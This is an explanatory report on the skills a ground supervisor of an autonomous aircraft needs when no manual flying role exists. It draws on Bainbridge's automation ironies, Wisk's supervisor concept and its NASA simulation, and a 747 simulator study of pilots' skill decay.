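# Which competencies a supervisor of a fully autonomous aircraft must keep when there is no manual flying role

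## The supervisor's job and the four competencies it rests on

A fully autonomous aircraft flies with nobody at the controls, either on board or on the ground. Its computers steer it, keep it clear of other traffic and handle most failures. A supervisor on the ground is responsible for one or more aircraft and gives them high-level commands, but has no control stick or other means of steering them. For example, the supervisor can choose another landing site, and the aircraft works out the turn, descent and touchdown by itself. Some manufacturers are developing cargo aircraft and air taxis that work this way. One is the American company Wisk, whose planned air taxi a supervisor can divert but cannot fly by hand.

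Much of what aviation authorities require of a pilot is manual flying skill, which a supervisor without flight controls has no use for. The supervisor still needs a pilot's thinking skills, and these may matter more than before because the supervisor cannot make up for a poor decision by flying well.

Blanks, Cook and colleagues, in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM, describe this person as "over-the-loop". The human monitors and gives guidance, while the automation has authority to act without waiting for approval. They separate control authority, which is roughly the power to steer, from command authority, the power to decide what the flight should do. Software can take over the first without taking over all of the second. Under US rules, they point out, only the pilot in command may break a rule to meet an emergency in flight,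 and that person must account for the decision afterwards. Can someone do that job who is never able to take direct control? Blanks and colleagues ask the question and leave it open. (Their group included people from Wisk and from the drone-delivery company Wing, so firms with a stake in the answer helped to frame it.)

### Where such aircraft fly in late 2026

In the United States, no electric air taxi has a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of an aircraft design, and nobody bought a ticket for one in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (an eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically) (2026). The autonomous flight that drew the most notice was in a converted Cessna Caravan, the J208, owned by the air-taxi developer Joby. The aircraft had logged more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours by September, according to Halldale's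 *Joby Advances Air Taxi and Autonomous Flight Programs*. That month it flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). An operator on the ground monitored the flights. A safety pilot was also on board but, Joby said, made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics also carried a safety pilot when it flew an automated Caravan in Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California. The exception in AIN's account is Elroy Air's Chaparral, a cargo aircraft that the helicopter operator Bristow flew on demonstrations in Louisiana with nobody aboard.

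China has gone further. EHang's EH216-S is a two-seater with no controls in the cabin and a command link to a centre on the ground. EHang has made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights with it in the city of Hefei, a company executive told 闫 (*Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, 2026). On the evidence up to autumn 2026, however, the public cannot yet buy a seat. Moran (*The flying taxi has been "five years away*, 2026) wrote in July that tickets were on sale, but the journalist who visited the site that month for 凤凰网安徽's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026) found no public sales, only trial flights for staff and invited guests. In late August, EHang's chief executive told investors that approval for commercial flights in Hefei had slipped after a serious accident to a piloted light aircraft unconnected with the company (吴, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 2026). A September article, *Testbetrieb für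 Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe* (陈, 2026), describes the official start of a commercial trial phase, but Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay*, from the same autumn, describes an indefinite regulatory stall in China.

Even the Hefei flights exercise only part of the supervisor's job. Moran reports that the operating certificates allow the aircraft to carry one passenger at a time, hover and circle inside a set zone, and return to the same pad, so the supervisor has little occasion to choose a different place to land. EHang told investors, according to Moran, that it spent part of the year between those certificates and the planned opening training and certifying ground crew. When a safety pilot is on board, as on the Joby flights, the person on the ground is not the last human able to step in. Supervisors therefore have very little operating record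 of doing the whole job alone, and most of the evidence about their competencies has to come from related work in airline flying, dispatch and drones.

### The commands, and what the supervisor must know to give them

The mildest command is a hold, which keeps the aircraft waiting in a defined pattern or place. In an airliner with an hour of spare fuel, a hold is often a way to put off a decision. But the EH216-S has a published flight time of up to 25 minutes, so a five-minute hold uses a fifth of its longest possible flight. The supervisor has to know how much energy is left after setting aside a reserve for landing, and whether the waiting place will stay clear of traffic and weather. The supervisor also has to make a harder judgment about whether the reason for waiting will go away in time. For example, holding for a blocked pad makes sense if the pad will be free in three minutes.

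A diversion sends the aircraft to a landing site other than the planned one. The supervisor needs to know which sites the aircraft can reach in the current wind, whether each is open and unoccupied, and what the aircraft would encounter on the way. The supervisor also needs to consider what happens after landing, because a site that suits a parcel may be bad for a passenger who feels ill.

A supervisor who orders the aircraft to land now accepts unprepared ground because staying in the air looks worse. To make that comparison, the supervisor has to know what has failed, how quickly it will get worse, and what is underneath the aircraft, such as people, wires, water or a slope. The supervisor also has to know how much of the ground the aircraft's sensors can check, and what the aircraft will do if they find an obstacle.

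Flight termination means deliberately ending the flight at once, for example by cutting the engine or releasing a parachute, even if this damages the aircraft. The supervisor must know whether the aircraft can still be saved and where it will come down. They must also know when to act, since an aircraft over empty land now may be over houses in a minute.

These orders differ in how reversible they are. The supervisor can end a hold moments after it begins. A diversion is reversible until the aircraft no longer has the energy to reach its original destination, and the screen may not change when that happens. Termination is irreversible. All of these orders depend on the radio or data connection. If it fails (a lost link), the aircraft follows whatever its designers or operator set up beforehand, and the supervisor has to know what that is to warn the right people.

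The supervisor can also leave the aircraft alone, which is the right choice on most days. This requires the same knowledge as the other choices, because a supervisor who lets a flight continue toward a storm when the automation shows no sign of a problem has still made a decision about the storm.

### Four competencies

A competency is knowledge, skill and judgement combined well enough to do a task to a stated standard. Using the commands requires four competencies.

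Judgement means weighing consequences when no rule settles the matter. For example, if a passenger reports chest pain and the nearest landing place is a closed airfield, the supervisor has to decide whether to break the rule against landing there or fly eight minutes further to the nearest open airfield.

Systems knowledge means knowing how the aircraft and its automation work, what they will do next and how they fail. The EH216-S has sixteen rotors and can continue flying safely after some of them fail, according to 闫. A supervisor who sees a rotor warning needs to know how many rotors the aircraft can safely lose, with how heavy a load, and whether it will already have begun an early landing on its own.

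Airspace awareness is knowing what surrounds the aircraft and how that will change. It covers traffic, weather, terrain, restrictions and the intentions of air traffic controllers. For instance, an alternative landing pad may be free now while a medical helicopter is four minutes away.

Contingency decision-making is choosing what to do when a flight deviates from its plan. For example, if the planned pad is blocked and the battery allows nine more minutes, the supervisor must compare holding with two possible diversions and choose one while all three are still available.

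The four competencies overlap. A contingency decision uses the other three, and nearly everything involves judgement. The division is still useful because each competency requires different training, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, someone who knows the aircraft thoroughly may be unable to anticipate how traffic in a busy airspace will develop.

Designers could also have some of the supervisor's decisions made before the flight. Blanks and colleagues suggest that an operating company might write contingency actions, including some that depart from normal rules, and have the regulator approve them. The people making these decisions would then have time to think and colleagues who could object. The supervisor would still have to decide whether the approved actions cover a situation, and handle it if they don't.

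### Three ways a competency can be missing

A supervisor might divert an aircraft to a pad that it reaches with almost no energy left, and this could happen for different reasons. The supervisor may be a former helicopter pilot who once calculated wind and range easily but has not done so for two years. This is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of use. Or the supervisor may be a recruit who passed a written test on wind and range but never had to apply it to a moving aircraft, so the competency never formed. Or an experienced supervisor, in good practice, may have the competency but lack the current picture, having taken over the aircraft from a colleague three minutes ago and not noticed that the headwind has doubled.

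An observer would see the same error in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy. Refresher practice suits the former pilot, while the recruit has nothing to refresh and needs a first course with realistic exercises. Neither kind of training would help the experienced supervisor, whose mistake a better handover or display would have prevented.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a mechanism behind each of these failures. Bainbridge wrote that people's ability to retrieve knowledge from memory depends on how often they use it. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through using it and seeing whether it worked, so people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. Operators also make decisions using a running mental account of the process, which takes time to build because it consists of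 predictions and decisions they have already worked out, rather than raw readings. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The comparison with aircraft is rough, since a chemical plant is slower and has more parts, but an EH216-S's longest flight lasts 25 minutes, about as long as those operators might spend preparing.

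The difference between losing a skill and never acquiring it matters in practice for supervisors who have never been pilots. Most research on automation and flying skill tests people who learned to fly first and then used the skill less. It can show which skills fade, but not whether someone who starts out as a supervisor would develop the same competency, or how much practice that would take. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, an airline captain who moves to a supervision centre brings flying experience, but the captain's successor may have none, so a centre that did well with its first staff could not assume that their replacements would do as well.

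### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about process industries such as chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and therefore automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which nobody has planned as a job. These tasks largely involve abnormal situations, which are rare and difficult, while the machine does the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice. When the operator does have to act, something is probably wrong with the process, so the task requires more skill than usual, even though the operator's skill has declined.

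Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine timing of control movements, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when taking over. An aircraft without manual controls removes that problem, but its supervisor still needs cognitive skills such as estimating, predicting and diagnosing. Their loss is at least as concerning. When researchers tested airline pilots in a 747 simulator without automation, the pilots' cognitive skills were weaker than their manual flying skills.

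Watching the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even a highly motivated person could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, and someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. A person also cannot check each step of a computer's decisions when the computer decides faster and uses more information than people can. A human monitor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, as when a supervisor sees an aircraft turn to avoid traffic.

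Bainbridge's 1983 argument is a few pages of reasoning supported by studies of plant operators and laboratory work on attention, none of which tested people who supervise aircraft. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems still unresolved and counted some 1,800 scholarly works citing the original, though citations measure influence more than truth. Strauch's review also describes a more useful experiment, in which Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored it under automatic control. This finding is worrying for a job with no manual control, although detecting a fault in a control task is a different skill from choosing a landing site.

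A fair objection is that the supervisor of an autonomous aircraft has a smaller task than Bainbridge's operator, who had to take over the process suddenly and by hand. The aircraft always flies itself, and the supervisor only gives it a new goal, perhaps chosen from a short list of sites it has already checked. Bainbridge had doubts about such lists, though. She wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. Choosing among the sites also still depends on knowledge and a current picture of the situation, both of which will be in short supply according to her argument.

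Bainbridge's remedies fit the supervisor only in part. She would have a process shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap, but she gives an aircraft in flight as a case where this would not work. She also proposed that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift. But this supervisor has no manual controls, and an operating company is unlikely to divert paying passengers for practice, so practice has to take place in simulators. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but faults that appear as changes over time need a dynamic one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Written procedures are not enough either, because they cannot cover every case and the operator is there to deal with the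 ones they miss.

An operator whose plant raises alarms all day gets this practice as part of normal work. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may therefore require the most spending on training. As autonomous aircraft become more reliable, each supervisor will order fewer real diversions and will have to rely more on exercises to learn about diverting.

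## Wisk's air taxi supervisor: diverting an aircraft that cannot be flown by hand

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is developing the Generation 6, a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit. The company calls the person on the ground a multi-vehicle supervisor. According to Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* (2023), the supervisor starts each flight, monitors it from an operations centre and talks to air traffic control. The supervisor has no stick or pedals, but can redirect the aircraft if its landing site becomes unavailable or a controller wants it to go elsewhere, and can order an immediate precautionary landing.

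The supervisor of the first test flight, in December 2025, had a computer mouse. Guillaume Beauchamp, who oversees the aircraft's development, told Aerospace America that the aircraft has preset behaviours for when something goes wrong, such as landing as soon as possible or landing immediately. It also has a termination system that would make it crash. Wisk does not intend this prototype to carry people, and its job description for passenger flights does not list termination among the supervisor's commands.

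Wisk hopes to have the design certified by 2030. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that the company was still testing in November 2026, when it opened a landing pad at Hollister, California, to try out landings without GPS. Nobody has yet supervised one of these aircraft with passengers on board, so Wisk's account of the job describes a plan.

### How much the supervisor decides

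Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy, expected supervisors to have very little to do on a normal day. In Aviation Week's *wisk aero exec describes autonomy first approach*, he said they might approve takeoffs, follow the weather and perhaps talk to controllers. If something critical fails, the aircraft starts to land without waiting for a human. Lovegren said this is because people are bad at switching suddenly from a relaxed state to intense activity, a worry Bainbridge also had about plant operators.

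Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which Wisk helped to write, still leaves some decisions to the supervisor. When equipment fails or a passenger falls ill, the aircraft's software normally starts the response, but the supervisor can override it while the data link works. The aircraft needs nobody's approval to avoid a collision or to follow its stored procedure after a lost link. If the landing site cannot accept the aircraft, the supervisor decides whether it should hold, arrive later or divert.

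The supervisor can also enter a heading and an altitude when a controller asks for them, much as an airline pilot does with an autopilot. The supervisor then has to picture where the new heading leads and what is in the way. Boeing expects this to be rare and suggests that a supervisor doing it may need to oversee fewer aircraft.

Butterworth-Hayes, in *Wisk Aero's latest ConOps*, objected that the plan leaves unclear which incidents would require the supervisor to change the flight path. A closed landing site partly shows what a human would add if the aircraft can deal with every hazard, because sensors may detect a broken-down vehicle on the pad but cannot determine how long the people on the ground will take to move it. The objection is stronger for the supervisor's power to override the software. Overruling the software during an equipment failure requires knowing that it is wrong, which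 takes more systems knowledge than choosing between two pads, and Boeing's plan gives no criteria for when to overrule it.

### One diversion from start to finish

The steps below come from Boeing's plan. Boeing and Wisk do not say which competencies the steps need, so matching competencies to steps requires interpretation.

A diversion depends partly on work done before takeoff. A colleague called the fleet manager prepares a flight plan with the expected energy use, the reserve and the alternate landing sites. The supervisor reviews the plan and either rejects it or accepts legal responsibility for the flight. Systems knowledge helps the supervisor tell whether the expected energy use is plausible for that day's load and wind. Rejecting the plan also takes judgement, because the software and a colleague have already approved it and passengers may be waiting.

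As the aircraft nears its destination, the supervisor checks with the controller and the manager of the vertiport (a landing site for air taxis) that the landing slot is still available. If the manager replies that another aircraft has broken down on the pad, the supervisor needs airspace awareness, including knowledge of which other aircraft are heading there and where they could wait without getting in each other's way.

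The supervisor next needs to establish what the aircraft will do if nobody intervenes. Software on board and at the supervisor's station tracks the remaining energy throughout the flight. If the aircraft projects that it will not have enough to continue to its destination, it diverts to an alternate by itself. A supervisor with good systems knowledge knows how close the aircraft is to diverting and which alternate it would choose. Without that knowledge, the supervisor might be surprised when the aircraft diverts.

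The supervisor then has little time for contingency decision-making, which here means choosing between holding, a later arrival and a diversion. At the planned cruising speed of 110 to 120 knots, the aircraft covers about two nautical miles a minute, and trips typically span 30 to 60 nautical miles. Boeing also wants such aircraft to carry less spare energy than today's instrument flight rules require, arguing that closer monitoring makes up for the difference. This would save weight but give the supervisor less time to wait for better information.

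If the aircraft has to divert, the supervisor also has to choose where. The preferred alternate is another vertiport with spare capacity, because it has services for passengers. Boeing's plan also includes emergency landing zones along the route. Some have sensors that show whether they are clear, and others are open places surveyed in advance, such as golf courses, where the aircraft is unlikely to encounter people. The supervisor needs airspace awareness to know which sites the aircraft can reach safely, and judgement to choose among them when, for example, the nearest is a golf course and one of the passengers cannot walk far.

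In controlled airspace, the supervisor has to ask a controller to approve the change. Airspace awareness also helps the supervisor anticipate what the controller can accept. The controller will probably refuse a request that sends the aircraft across an airport's arrival path, which would add another minute of discussion.

The supervisor then sends the new plan. Checking that the aircraft has accepted it and will arrive with enough energy requires systems knowledge. Colleagues may take over the supervisor's other aircraft in the meantime, which requires a good handover. At the new site, the supervisor confirms that the landing area is clear, makes a final system check and tells the aircraft to land.

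### A closed pad and three aircraft

In an invented example, a vertiport's only pad closes at minute 0, and the manager expects to reopen it at minute 15. One supervisor has three aircraft due to arrive at minutes 2, 6 and 10. Each can hold for 12 minutes after it arrives and still reach an alternate with its reserve intact, so the latest they can leave for the alternate is minute 14, 18 and 22 respectively.

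| Aircraft | Arrives | Must leave by | If the pad reopens at minute 15 | If the pad reopens at minute 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minute 2 | Minute 14 | Diverts | Diverts |
| B | Minute 6 | Minute 18 | Lands | Diverts |
| C | Minute 10 | Minute 22 | Lands | Lands |

Aircraft A would run out of waiting time a minute before the pad reopens, so it has to divert. B and C can wait. If the reopening is delayed to minute 20, B has to divert too.

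Software can do these sums faster and more reliably than a person. It is harder to know whether to trust the 15-minute estimate. B can tolerate a delay of three minutes and C seven, so the supervisor has to judge how likely the pad is to reopen more than three minutes late. The estimate is probably good if the manager's staff are sweeping up gravel, as they have done many times, but it may be little more than a guess if they are trying to move an aircraft with a jammed wheel. Supervisors need practice to tell these situations apart, and they get little if they rarely deal with closures.

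Suppose that at minute 17 the manager says the pad needs two more minutes. The supervisor should still send B away, because the pad would reopen at minute 19 and B must leave by minute 18. Waiting would be tempting because B has already waited eleven minutes and the pad is nearly ready, especially if the manager sounds confident.

The 12 minutes of holding time is also an estimate. If a stronger headwind on the way to the alternate reduces it to 10 minutes, the latest departure times become minutes 12, 16 and 20. B then has one minute to spare even if the pad reopens on time, and C has no margin if it reopens at minute 20. A supervisor who treats the original 12 minutes as a fixed property of the aircraft may not notice that the plan has changed.

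The supervisor also has to decide when to send A to the alternate. Holding it until minute 14 helps only if the pad reopens early. If it leaves at minute 2, it arrives with 12 more minutes of energy and the supervisor can concentrate on the other two aircraft, but its passengers have no chance of landing where they wanted to go. No rule in the example settles this, and a reasonable supervisor could choose either.

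If the supervisor waits too long, each aircraft should divert automatically before it runs short of energy, but the alternate may have room for only one of them. Under Boeing's plan, vertiport managers allow for diversions and fleet managers coordinate the response to larger disruptions. This should help, but somebody still has to notice that A has taken the space B needs.

Designers could also have the software use records of past closures to calculate the chance of a late reopening. For common causes, its estimates might well be better than a supervisor's. The supervisor would then matter mainly for unusual closures, for which records and human experience are both scarce, and for information missing from the database, such as the manager mentioning that the tow truck has not arrived yet.

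### Qualifications still to be determined

In November 2023 Wisk wrote that it did not yet know what qualifications a supervisor would need, and asked whether the person should be a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. Handling the closed pad takes skills from both jobs. Pilots are used to weighing their remaining energy against the distance to an alternate, and controllers are used to keeping several waiting aircraft in order.

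Wisk said it would suggest requirements to the Federal Aviation Administration, which would make the final decision. It had already tried out its control station with both pilots and non-pilots but did not publish a comparison. A comparison could show whether people without flying experience make worse diversion decisions or just need longer to learn.

Wisk also wants to recruit from a wider group than airlines do, such as a person in a wheelchair who would not qualify to fly a commercial airliner. This seems reasonable, because none of the four competencies depends on being able to walk. But a wider group will probably include people who have never piloted an aircraft, so more would depend on Wisk's training.

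Wisk's later public statements do not settle who may become a supervisor. *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) explains how the company measures supervisors' workload and errors, but does not give entry requirements. Wisk's web page *How Autonomous Flight Works*, current in December 2026, lists the supervisor's duties without mentioning a licence, a training course or previous experience. The company has also proposed "automated flight rules" alongside today's visual and instrument flight rules. These would define the supervisor's role, according to FLYING Magazine's *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (2026), but they are still a proposal.

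### The 2026 simulation with NASA

In July 2026 Wisk announced that it had tested one supervisor with three simulated aircraft. The test lasted four days, according to Brinkmann, a reporter for Aerospace America. Engineers connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to an airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The aircraft followed set instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart. NASA provided real air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures while also handling conventional traffic.

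Some scenarios resembled the diversion described above. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that an emergency might lead to an aircraft abandoning its approach and landing elsewhere. In some cases a supervisor had more than one emergency at a time. This is a demanding test of contingency decision-making, since attention given to one aircraft leaves less for the others.

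The teams recorded how quickly supervisors responded to messages, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation, according to Wisk (2026). They measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt, and the Bedford Workload Scale, on which people rate their spare capacity during a task.

Wisk concluded that the simulation had substantiated the feasibility of one person supervising three aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, wrote more cautiously that the exercise evaluated whether one person could do this. The caution is justified because Wisk's announcement contains no response times, workload scores or error counts, and omits how many supervisors took part and whether they had been pilots. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights the simulation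 included, and NASA does not appear to have published a report of the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the supervisors handled the simultaneous emergencies comfortably or barely.

The measures also limit what the results could show about competency. A supervisor may answer a controller within seconds, report a low workload and still send the aircraft to the wrong place. To assess the decisions, researchers would need to know which options the supervisor had at each moment and whether the supervisor chose a good one. Wisk may have some of this information, since it says it records errors, completed tasks and eye movements in its own simulations.

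Even if Wisk published all its data and the results were excellent, they would still come from people who had prepared for a test and knew that something was likely to go wrong. Erick Corona, Wisk's head of system and operations integration, called the simulation a "high-workload environment". That is almost the opposite of the quiet job Lovegren described, in which a supervisor may go for months without an emergency.

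Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervisor oversees 20 flights per shift, works 20 shifts a month, and has to divert one flight in 2,000. The supervisor would then order a diversion about once every five months. A four-day simulation with one diversion a day would give the supervisor the same number of diversions as about 20 months of normal work.

Over those five months, the supervisor's skill at estimating holding time and finding alternates within reach might decay. After hundreds of uneventful flights, the supervisor might also stop checking the software's suggestions carefully. Neither change has time to develop in four days, especially when frequent emergencies keep the supervisors practiced and alert.

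A study of skill decay would have to include a long period without diversions. Researchers could test supervisors soon after training, let them do routine work for six months, and then simulate a landing pad closure without warning. A second group would do the same routine work but practise diversions every month. If the first group did worse than the second, the likely reason would be lack of practice. If both groups did badly, the cause might be something else, such as poor initial training or a confusing display.

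A short test is still worth doing. If freshly prepared supervisors lost track of three aircraft within four days, studying what happens after six months would have little point. If they did well, the result would show roughly what supervisors can do at their best and provide a baseline for later tests.

Cindy Comer, who is in charge of certification at Wisk, told FLYING Magazine in *Breaking New Ground* (2026) that the company needs to carry out the actual flight tests and that simulation is a bonus. The magazine also reports that Wisk plans to fly the Generation 6 frequently in a federal trial programme with the Texas Department of Transportation. If that programme includes long periods of routine supervision, Wisk could test its supervisors before and after them.

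## Airline pilots tested without automation in a 747 simulator

Nobody has yet tested air taxi supervisors after months of uneventful work, but airline pilots also spend much of their time watching automation fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of its position and handling a false instrument reading, and a supervisor needs both abilities.

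### An earlier experiment on forgetting

The 747 test built on *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, 1971), a study in which people learned to fly by instruments, went four months without flying and were tested again. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a literature review for NASA, summarises the method from the team's original report. After four hours in a classroom, 26 male students at the University of Illinois flew the same 50-minute mission once a day in a Link trainer, an early ground-based simulator. One group flew it five times and the other ten.

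The researchers scored how closely the students held altitude, speed, bank and heading, and whether they carried out the step-by-step procedures they had learned. After the break, the students controlled the aircraft slightly less well, but never by enough to matter in operation, and they needed only two to four flights to recover. Their performance on procedures declined more. The share of possible errors they made rose by 16.5 percentage points in the group with ten practice flights and by 20.1 points in the group with five. The group with more practice did better both before and after the break.

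Casner and colleagues say these students lost cognitive skills, such as picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations. That is a broad reading of the experiment. Forgetting a step in a memorised sequence is a different failure from losing track of where the aircraft is, and a supervisor should worry more about losing track of the aircraft.

Gardlin and Sitterley also argued that steering is easier to remember than a typical procedure mainly because it is better organised in space and time, not because there are two kinds of task, one durable and one fragile. A 1976 review by Prophet, quoted by Gawron (2019) in *The Doing*, came to the same conclusion. If they are right, a diversion procedure in which each step follows logically from the last should be easier to remember without practice than an arbitrary list of steps.

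### How the 747 pilots flew by hand

The 16 pilots were seven captains and nine first officers from US airlines, all current on the 747-400. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying into Memphis, an airport most did not know. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out tasks on request but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions. A real copilot would catch some errors, so the results are for pilots working more or less alone, as a supervisor might.

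The experiment had three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot steered and the pilot watched. At the middle level, the pilot steered by hand, following a flight director, a display that calculates which way to steer, while an autothrottle controlled the engines. At the lowest level, the pilot had neither autopilot nor flight director and worked out the steering from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying, but only two still practised it even occasionally. Eleven sometimes practised hand flying with the flight director on.

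During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 with the flight director and 7 on raw data. They missed 1, 5 and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. On the final approach without a flight director, one pilot drifted off the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline and two left the beam that marks the descent path. They noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The weakest result came in the missed approach, the climb away from a runway after giving up a landing. Pilots on raw data missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The article's prose reverses these two conditions; the counts here come from its table.)

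Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact, if a little rusty. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown on raw data. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. A supervisor has no controls to fly with, but the finding weakens the 747 study's well-known contrast between hand-flying and thinking skills. Both fade, so the question is how much faster thinking skills do.

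### Navigating without the flight computer

An airliner's flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position, switches to each new leg and draws a map. The researchers had the pilots fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach without the computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate this way but no longer practised it.

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, and fifteen reached it. Four pilots then missed a total of five altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, because they did not start descending to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

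Only one of the 16 pilots made no navigation errors. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway has to give up the landing. Four of the seven had not set the final course printed on their chart and passed at least two nautical miles east of the point. The other three announced it at least three miles too early or too late. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning it.

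The pilots could operate the beacons, so Casner and colleagues concluded that they struggled because they had stopped looking back at the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science (*How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance*, 2014) that a pilot without the computer has to build a mental picture of the flight, rely on it and keep it up to date.

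The gap between pilots' manual flying and cognitive skills is smaller in the error counts than in the study's summary. The published figures add up to 34 errors in 336 assignments (10%) when pilots flew on raw data, and 27 errors in 160 navigation tasks (17%). The navigation errors were more dangerous, though, because flying 15 knots too fast is usually easy to correct, while a pilot who descends below the minimum altitude may hit terrain or an obstacle.

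Lack of practice may also partly explain why the pilots' navigation skills were worse than their hand flying. Most of them still flew by hand sometimes, at least with the flight director, but none ever navigated by beacon.

### Three false instruments

The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. In one, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another, the heading indicator showed the wrong direction. In both cases, other instruments in the cockpit were correct. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading false.

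| Failure | Noticed | Cross-checked | Consequence | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. When the problem was with the altimeter, however, five pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 pilots who did cross-check also left theirs, so a cross-check might not have kept the five at their altitude. If cross-checking made no difference, there would be about an 18% chance that all five pilots who didn't do it would be among the 12 who strayed. The researchers counted a cross-check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned to look, so they may have missed some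 quick glances.

The false airspeed was harder to handle than to diagnose. When an aircraft nears a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift, a device called a stick shaker rattles the control column. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

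These results may reflect a gap in training rather than decay, since pilots who never learned a general method of troubleshooting could not have forgotten it. Casner told Inside Science that pilots were well aware of the problems but that "we're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting". Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training covers only a few familiar failures. A comparison of seven pilots with nine could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason to vary the faults in a supervisor's exercises.

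### What the pilots were thinking about

Roughly every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot steering, 12% when they followed the flight director by hand, and 7% when they flew on raw data. The figure was also 20% with the flight management computer, compared with 5% without it.

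Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stick-shaker warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Mind-wandering statistically accounted for about 31% of the variance in navigation errors and about 58% of the variance in warnings.

With only sixteen pilots, these correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.09 to 0.83 for the first and 0.42 to 0.91 for the second, so the link with navigation errors could be very weak. The study found no significant link between mind-wandering and hand-flying errors. Of the three instrument failures, it reports a significant link only for the airspeed failure.

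Casner and colleagues favour an explanation based on habit, in which pilots who stop following the flight whenever the computer is working get no practice at following it and lose the skill over the years. But a pilot might also have been tired or bored that day and made more mistakes without having lost any skill, or a weaker pilot might be prone to both mind-wandering and errors. A single day of testing cannot show which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the cause, because practice would help a supervisor whose skill has faded, while a tired one needs a shorter shift.

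In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked a different group of 18 pilots the same questions during a simulated arrival in New York. With more automation, the pilots spent more of their thoughts on the wider flight (56% compared with 29%) and about the same share on unrelated matters (18% compared with 21%). This comparison is rough because only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level of automation, but it suggests that a supervisor freed from steering would use part of the time to think ahead. The pilots' minds wandered more when the flight was going well (21%) than when they were missing a required altitude or speed (7%).

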